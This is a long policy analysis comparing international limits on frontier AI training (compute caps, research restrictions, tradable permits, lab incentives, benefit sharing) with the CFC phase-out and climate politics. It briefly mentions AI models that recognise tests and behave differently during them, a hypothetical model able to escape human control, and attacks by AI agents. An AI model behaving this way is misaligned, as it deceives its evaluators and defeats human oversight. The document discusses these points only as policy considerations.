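Nobody has yet shown that any of these designs would remain safe if it were as capable as the systems that states would give up. AlphaFold is safe partly because its abilities are so limited. The case for Scientist AI's safety is an argument about a system that does not exist, and proofs about small programs reveal little about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

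CFC producers also had to test their substitutes for years, but their task was easier because a refrigerant behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a refrigerator. Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good test results are weaker evidence for a capable model than for a chemical.

Waiting for better evidence carries its own risk. According to Wiblin, critics fear that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. He also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve current models. If patching cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would reduce the risk by four times as much as a perfect design that later removed the last 10 points. Bengio replied that the two efforts are compatible and that his would cost a small fraction of what companies already spend. He also wants to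 use an early, unproven version of Scientist AI as a monitor to gain time for a better one.

For a state deciding on restraint now, the general-purpose substitutes are therefore closer to where CFC replacements stood in 1976 than in 1987. Researchers have candidates, but no producer has matched the chemical industry's 1986 promise to deliver a substitute within five years. The chemists also knew roughly what molecule they were looking for, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a system can be both highly capable and free of aims.

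## What existing and compute-efficient AI can still deliver under a limit

People could keep using today's AI models even if governments stopped companies from training better ones. Existing models cost nothing extra to develop, but they do only part of what future models might do, and forecasts differ on how large that part is. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios for 2030, a halt would preserve most of the economic gain if AI makes no further jump in productivity, at most a quarter of it if AI makes one, and less than a tenth if it makes two.

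The share of AI's benefits that remains available under a limit could grow, because AI can improve without bigger training runs. But some of those improvements would make a limit on training less effective.

### Two versions of a compute cap

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that such AI could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

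| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took more than three times as much compute as it allows, according to Epoch AI's data. A rough estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is 66 times the cap. Running existing models would stay legal, and the coalition's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data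 centre.

The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a simpler agreement that only caps training compute. Finke points out that such a cap would not pause AI development, even if it were below what companies now use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

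### Getting more from existing models

The two versions differ most in how they treat research:

| Source of further gain | Scher and colleagues' draft | Compute cap alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wider adoption | Allowed | Allowed |
| Better tools around a fixed model | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a task) | Allowed up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | Allowed within the cap |
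| Cheaper running | Limited by restrictions on chips and algorithms | Allowed |
| Better training data | New methods need approval in larger runs | Allowed |
| Better training algorithms | Mostly forbidden for general-purpose AI | Allowed |

Wider adoption may be the largest source of gains at first, since most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI companies could also use the computers they no longer needed for research to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, this would allow 2.7 times as much use without new chips.

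Better tools can make an existing model much more useful. In 2024, researchers at Princeton let GPT-4 Turbo search through a program's files, edit them and run tests. It fixed about 12.5% of a set of real software bugs, compared with 1.3% when it could only read some of the files and write a single answer. Companies now build such tools into their products, so further gains may be smaller.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues compared ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Most raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

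Much of this would be legal under the draft treaty. If the ten-minute safety training that Huang and colleagues tested ran on eight H100s, it used at most 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the level at which monitoring starts. But the limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models, about 0.15% of the compute estimated for GPT-5, would probably rule out the long reinforcement learning that companies use to teach frontier models new skills.

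Running costs have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the lower rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years, which would make AI worthwhile for many uses that are now too expensive.

Some of that fall comes from competition and better chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that leaves out better chips and finds that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate is based on a few open models over a short period. Much of the saving comes from new small models that match older large ones, so it would continue only if companies could still train small models.

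### Better data and algorithms

Nobody knows how fast training is becoming more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, and Scher and colleagues assume 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds 4 or 5 for two families of models, with wide margins of error. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Estimates vary this much partly because companies often don't publish how much compute they use, and because each test becomes too easy for new models within a few years.

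Better data probably explains much of the improvement. Companies spend billions of dollars on it and also distil small models from larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train it.

Some of the gain in efficiency may also come from making training runs bigger. The innovations tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) made very small training runs only about 8 times as efficient. Epoch AI reports that extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but warns that this is a heroic extrapolation. If some algorithms help mainly in large runs, a cap would also slow the growth in efficiency, and forecasts based on past rates would be too high.

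### How quickly smaller and open models catch up

Open models, which anyone can download, have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best ones were four months behind on average. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Tests whose questions are public may overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 a model running on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the gap might be longer in real use.

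Much of today's frontier capability would therefore become cheap and widely available within a year or two, even if nobody trained a larger model. But these figures describe how fast developers reproduce what someone has already achieved, often by training on a better model's answers. Under a cap, developers could still train on the answers of existing frontier models, but they would have no better model to learn from, so progress beyond today's frontier would probably be slower.

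New models trained under the cap would also start far behind existing ones. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, it would be almost four years before a permitted run could match GPT-5. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the wait would be nearly two years. In the first years of a cap, people would therefore get most of the benefits of AI from models that already exist.

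Existing models can also do harm that a limit on training would not prevent. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

### How efficiency weakens a fixed cap

As an example with invented figures, suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect in January 2027, and the compute needed for any given capability halves every year. At that point, training a model that could greatly improve medical diagnosis takes 4 times the cap, and training one that could escape human control takes 32 times the cap. By January 2029, a company can legally train the medical model, so the cost of restraint to states, c, falls. By January 2032, it can legally train the dangerous model too, so the cap no longer protects anyone and its benefit,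 b, disappears.

At the faster rates that researchers have estimated, both dates come much sooner:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Medical model becomes legal | Dangerous model becomes legal | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | January 2029 | January 2032 | 3 years |
| 3 times | April 2028 | February 2030 | 23 months |
| 10 times | August 2027 | July 2028 | 11 months |
| 60 times | May 2027 | November 2027 | 6 months |

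Developers have already matched the capability of harmless models with much less compute. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, after using roughly 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by a speculative estimate. Gemma 2 9B, which Google released in June 2024, has the same score on Epoch AI's capability index but took only 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked Claude 2 but allowed an equally capable model less than a year later. However, Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly on the outputs of a larger model that a cap might have blocked.

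Finke expects states to raise a cap in steps as safety conditions are met, and recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out those conditions. Efficiency gains have much the same effect as raising the cap, but nobody checks whether they are safe.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

States could respond by lowering the cap. In the example where compute needs halve each year, the cap would have to do the same, reaching about 3 × 10²² FLOP by January 2032. New models would take less compute to train but would be no more capable than the best legal model of 2027. Developers still could not legally train the medical model while the rule lasted, unless the authorities exempted it.

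Lowering the cap also does little to prevent hidden training. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and roughly two years to perform 10²⁴. If training became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 11 weeks. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

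Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. This would keep the cap effective for longer, but states would lose some of the gains from efficiency. An algorithm that makes AI cheaper for a hospital may also make it cheaper for someone trying to build a dangerous model. The restriction would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

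Whether research restrictions are worth this sacrifice depends largely on how long the limit has to last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks states would probably need them for any restraint lasting more than a few months. In the example, a cap that leaves research unrestricted keeps the dangerous model illegal for 18 months even if efficiency grows tenfold a year. That might be enough for pacing if states have guessed correctly how much compute the dangerous model needs, but it is far too short for a halt of several decades.

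AI that does research makes both options harder. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research by much. Tadepalli notes that by October 2026, AI companies were reporting that AI had accelerated their research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute, AI progress became self-sustaining and kept accelerating. That share is not the probability that this will happen, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a cap would limit. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a cap alone.

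If existing models can speed up AI research substantially, states may also have to monitor how people use them. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, expects this to be much harder than monitoring training, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Under the draft, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check reliably. People would then lose the benefits of existing models too, so the case for existing AI as a substitute depends on whether states can monitor its use.

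### The comparison with recycling CFCs

Recycling and leak control let governments start cutting CFCs before the new refrigerants were ready. Similarly, better use of existing models could let governments limit AI before anyone has a safe general-purpose design.

A mechanic who needs half as much CFC does half the damage, because each kilogram does the same damage however well it is used. The danger from AI depends instead on what a model can do, and a better algorithm lets a company build a more capable model with the compute it is still allowed. Better algorithms also make hidden training easier, whereas better seals on air conditioners did not help anyone make CFCs in secret.

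The comparison works best for wider adoption, which helps more people without making any model more capable. It works less well for lower running costs, because a lab could use the savings to run more AI systems as researchers.

### Tradable compute permits

Tradable permits could make a limit on total compute less costly. Suppose a government limits two companies to 50 units of training compute each. One more unit would earn the first company $5 billion, while giving one up would lose the second $2 billion. If the second sells the first a permit for one unit at $3 billion, both are better off. The trade lowers the cost of the limit by $3 billion without changing total compute.

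In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes permits of this kind for high-stakes training, adjusted for risk. The stronger a company's safeguards, the fewer permits it would need per unit of compute. This would give companies a financial reason to make their models safer, though it relies on independent evaluators being able to judge the risk. Christoph also warns that companies might split training runs to stay below the threshold.

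Other permit proposals limit different things. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which governments cap the total production of computers and robots and auction the right to build them. That would limit the use of AI as well as its development. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit only the compute that serves consumers, mainly to encourage efficiency, and leave training unrestricted. A state worried about frontier AI would want the reverse, because using existing models is the substitute for training new ones.

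Permits suit carbon dioxide better than AI because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. A company that buys a hundred permits to train one large model may create a danger that a hundred small models would not. States would therefore still need a ceiling on each training run, and trading cannot reduce the cost of that ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the size of each run but not the total across runs, so companies would have nothing to trade.

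A government would also have to issue fewer permits each year as efficiency grows. The European Union issued too many when it started its carbon market, and the price crashed. Trading between rival countries would be harder still, because the United States would be reluctant to sell permits to Chinese labs that might use them to catch up. Most trading would probably stay within each country, where it would save less.

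## Who bears the cost and who profits from the substitute

A country's cost of restraint, c, is a total, so it doesn't show who pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banning a chemical would cost a country of 100 million households $1 billion a year. If each household pays $10 more a year for cooling, hardly anyone will notice. If one company loses the $1 billion, it can afford to spend a lot fighting the ban, and the towns where it has factories will probably support it.

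Suppose another ban costs households $50 each, or $5 billion in total, but three companies gain $2 billion by selling the replacement. The country's net cost is $3 billion, three times as high, yet this ban may pass more easily because it has rich supporters and no organised opponents. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

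### What CFC makers stood to gain

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of its profits. After American companies stopped using CFCs in spray cans, producers had more factories than they needed, so for over ten years they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont also had to give large customers big discounts.

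Producers could expect better margins on the substitutes. These were hard to make and required new plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. The big producers also planned to specialise in different compounds. A company selling 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at $1.50 a kilogram, with a 5% profit margin, would earn $7.5 million. If it sold only 40,000 tonnes of substitutes at $10 a kilogram, with a 15% margin, it would earn $60 million. The tonnages and margins are invented, but both prices are in line with forecasts from the time. CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007) reports that the replacements eventually earned DuPont more than CFCs had.

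Fewer than six large producers shared these gains, while everyone who bought a refrigerator or an air conditioner shared the costs. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance of environmentalists and producers a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not compete in the new markets.

### Whether profit changed DuPont's mind

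Profit alone does not explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986. A ban would also have created a market for expensive substitutes in 1980, when EPA proposed extending its controls beyond spray cans, but DuPont helped set up an industry group to fight that proposal.

Fear of uneven national rules explains the timing better. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American spray-can ban, while European companies carried on selling. By 1986 people at DuPont expected strict American regulation. A treaty would bind the Europeans as well, and it would probably be milder than an American law. The EPA wanted a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30. DuPont's support also depended on American officials ensuring that the treaty gave European producers no advantage. For companies, the treaty therefore removed something very like the rivalry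 loss, r.

The prospect of profit also helps to explain why DuPont didn't fight the treaty and why European producers, who faced less pressure at home, eventually accepted controls. Both cases fit Falkner's view that companies set the limits within which governments could act.

There is less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. It had promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health, and breaking that promise might have looked bad in court. But a skin cancer patient would have struggled to prove whose CFCs had caused the cancer, and Maxwell and Briscoe do not list liability among the company's reasons.

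DuPont credited the science for its decision to stop making CFCs. On March 4, 1988, its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, the company announced the decision. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, however, that DuPont had already settled the commercial question in 1986. The letter is still evidence against the idea that DuPont was pushing for a quick ban to sell substitutes, but the company had no reason to want one yet, because its substitutes still faced years of safety tests.

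DuPont could not be certain of profiting from substitutes. It had planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but Congress then restricted them. Electronics companies also stopped using DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC without waiting for a replacement.

### Why oil and coal companies can't do the same

DuPont could use its chemists to develop a replacement for CFCs and sell it to its existing customers, but an oil company's most valuable asset is usually its oil. If a barrel costs $20 to produce and sells for $70, the owner of the field earns $50. Nobody owns sunlight, so anyone with land and capital can build a solar plant, and competition pushes the price of the electricity down towards the cost of producing it.

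In 2015 Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins calculated that keeping warming below 2°C would mean leaving a third of the world's oil reserves, half of its gas and over 80% of its coal unused until 2050. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues estimated in 2022 that plausible changes in climate policy would wipe out more than $1 trillion of future profits from oil and gas fields. Most of that loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, some of them through their pensions.

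The political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets threatened by climate policy, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets threatened by warming, such as coastal property and farms. The contest is bitter because the losers may lose everything. On this account, cheaper solar power can weaken a coal company, leaving it less money for lobbying, but does not win the company over.

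A few companies have switched successfully. Denmark's state-controlled oil and gas company sold its fields in 2017, renamed itself Ørsted and became the largest developer of offshore wind farms. But its fields were small by the standards of the major oil companies. In 2025 BP, which had much more to lose, cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy and increased its spending on oil and gas.

Far more money is also at stake in climate policy than in ozone policy. CFCs were roughly a billion-dollar-a-year business, while the world buys about $2.5 trillion worth of oil a year at $70 a barrel. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits widely dispersed. They were right about the costs, but the benefits have since become more concentrated because companies that make solar panels and batteries now lobby too.

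### Which pattern the AI labs fit

Existing AI models are the most readily available substitute for future ones, and the leading labs already sell them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share filing. A slowdown would give the company longer to earn money from each model before paying for the next.

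A lab would lose that advantage if its rivals kept going. Customers can switch to a better model in days, and the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. So a lab could profit from pacing only if the rules also bound its competitors, just as DuPont could sell expensive refrigerants only if nobody else sold cheap CFCs. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators.

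A long halt would put the labs closer to the oil companies' position. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing, which is 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The computers could serve customers during a halt, but the company made those commitments expecting to have much better models to sell. A lab could therefore sincerely support a 60-day wait and still fight a permanent cap.

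### Self-interest or a response to incidents

Karpf argues that Amodei's September plan for pacing "amounts to a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The plan would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators based inside a lab would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned much less would be tempted to apply for one, and those who earned the same would probably depend on the industry's own funders. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

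EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, lists other ways the labs might gain. A voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. The labs could also recover their spending, and a pause would give them an excuse if their models stopped improving. This last benefit is hard to believe, since in November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

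Others mostly accept the appeal as sincere. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the September essay "a real reversal" and notes that Amodei attributes his change of mind to self-improving AI and the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic chooses what to leave out of its safety reports, which seems unlikely to attract customers. Even Karpf thinks the concern is genuine, though he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

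Developing AI faster and refusing to slow down unilaterally doesn't show whether a lab sincerely wants everyone to slow down, because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab that did would behave the same way until the others agreed. Choices that cost a lab money without binding its rivals are better evidence.

### What Anthropic says its delays cost

Amodei has described several such choices. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic delayed its first model by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He has since said that this lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. In October 2026 he discussed a more recent delay, in which Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but gave only a few cyber defence partners access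 until June (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He announced the latest delay on November 30 and called it "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

| Model | Delay | Cost, according to Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | About six months | The lead in consumer AI |
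| Mythos, 2026 | About four months for most customers | A significant part of a lead of several months |
| Next model, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | No figure |

None of these costs comes with a dollar amount, and Anthropic has an interest in making its sacrifices look large. Its revenue gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the latest delay. At 45% a quarter, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks. If the delay pushed all growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower, or $2.7 billion less in a quarter like the third. The true loss is probably much smaller, because much of the growth comes from customers finding new uses for existing models.

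Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share offering 11 days before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise suggests that investors thought a short delay would do the business little harm. However, one morning's price is weak evidence, especially since rumours were circulating that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

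Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose own list included deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and said the new policy was necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that the company's safety decisions did cost it a lot, but thinks it had to make several of them for other reasons.

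Anthropic's position on state laws also resembled DuPont's dislike of uneven rules, at least at first. A draft bill that leaked in October would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. By November 30, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed protecting companies from lawsuits just because they had complied with it. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both go against the company's financial interest, although they would cost it money only once they became law.

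DuPont's sincerity made little difference to the ozone layer, because scientists could measure chlorine in the air and see whether the rules were working. Nobody can measure the danger from AI nearly as well. A rule that mainly burdens a lab's competitors could therefore pass for a safety rule for years, so governments have more reason to worry about the motives of the companies advising them.

### Chip makers, lenders and smaller developers

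Chip makers could profit from a mild slowdown, since serving more customers also requires chips. A cap on total computing would hurt them badly. They would also lose sales under Amodei's plan, which would restrict chip exports to any company or country that does not agree to prioritise safety. A deal with China that relaxed export controls would increase their sales, so they might prefer a treaty to American rules alone.

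Lenders that finance data centres gain little when a new model succeeds but can lose a lot if borrowers stop paying. Slower progress might suit them if it kept today's chips useful for longer, because those chips are often part of the collateral. A sudden halt would be dangerous for them if AI companies tried to cancel their contracts.

The effect on smaller labs depends largely on where the rules set their thresholds. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25% to the cost of a $100 million run. If the rules cover only the most capable models, smaller labs avoid this cost and get extra time to catch up.

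Developers of open models have more to lose. Once they publish a model, they cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, so a rule that required either would end their business in its present form. They might also have fewer new frontier models to learn from. In this respect they resemble the small CFC producers, except that several of the strongest, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Beijing could easily see a rule against open models as an attempt to protect American companies. But exempting open models would leave a large gap. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after the company first had Mythos.

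### How the Multilateral Fund compensates countries

A treaty can also pay those who would lose from it. Developing countries argued in the ozone talks that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs. But CFC use in developing countries was growing quickly, so the treaty would have failed without them. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays these countries' extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment for a different refrigerant, the Fund can pay for the conversion but not for a bigger factory.

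Rich countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, and a committee with equal numbers of rich and developing countries approves its projects. Every three years the parties set a new budget after the treaty's technical panel estimates what developing countries will need. The budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. The fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is about $425,000 per project.

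Some of this money probably also benefited the large chemical companies, because factories that stopped using CFCs often bought substitutes from them. The companies also kept control of their technology, since governments refused to make them license it to developing countries.

The latest budget talks were harder. The panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica reported in November 2026. Governments agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate. But with so much money unspent, a shortage of funds may not have been holding projects back. The plans for reducing HFCs that the Fund has approved so far are fairly cheap, at $174.5 million for 91 countries.

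### Climate finance

Climate finance is far larger than the Multilateral Fund for ozone but has produced less agreement. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that level two years late. In 2024 they agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, about 1,300 times the Multilateral Fund's new yearly budget. One of the smaller climate channels, the Global Environment Facility, which also pays for nature conservation, has pledges of over $4.5 billion for its current funding round, an amount the Multilateral Fund took 35 years to hand out.

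Developing countries still consider the sums inadequate, partly because replacing an energy system costs much more than replacing a refrigerant. Most public climate finance also comes as loans, while the ozone fund mainly gives grants.

Climate finance mostly pays for clean energy and for protection against warming. Very little of it compensates the owners of fossil fuels for leaving them in the ground. In 2007, Ecuador offered not to drill under part of Yasuní National Park in return for $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected the oil to earn. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, and it withdrew the offer.

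### Sharing the benefits of AI

Most countries cannot build frontier AI, so they would give up little by promising not to. They would still lose if limits delayed better medicine or cheaper services, and a treaty would need their help to stop developers from moving abroad. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading AI states could offer such countries: resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; or a share of the profits. The leading states could make any of these conditional on the recipients following safety rules.

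Chips are the riskiest offer because a country could use them to train the models that the treaty forbids. A refrigerator factory converted by the ozone fund could not easily make anything dangerous. Money carries less risk of this kind, though a state could spend it on chips. Anthropic has contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but nobody has yet set up an AI fund that pays states for accepting limits.

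Access to existing models may be the cheapest offer, because the developers have already paid to train them. A slowdown would also leave companies with more computing power to serve customers, and governments could reserve some of it for poorer countries. But Dennis and colleagues point out that the market may spread AI quickly anyway, which would make the offer worth little. In many poorer countries, computers and reliable internet connections are scarcer than models. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that current trends could exclude billions of people from AI's benefits.

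Governments may also be unwilling to share. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* lists obstacles including the military uses of AI, the lack of common rules on intellectual property, and private companies that see little profit in poorer countries.

None of these offers would do much for China, which has its own models and cares more about its position relative to the United States. China might value advanced chips, but supplying them would reduce the American compute lead that makes US officials willing to consider slowing down.

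Even a country that wanted access to American models might hesitate to depend on them. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. A company can cut off a foreign customer's access to a model within minutes, so a promise of access is easy to enforce against a state that breaks the rules, but also easy to abuse. By contrast, a factory that the ozone fund had converted could keep running even if its government later fell out with the donors.
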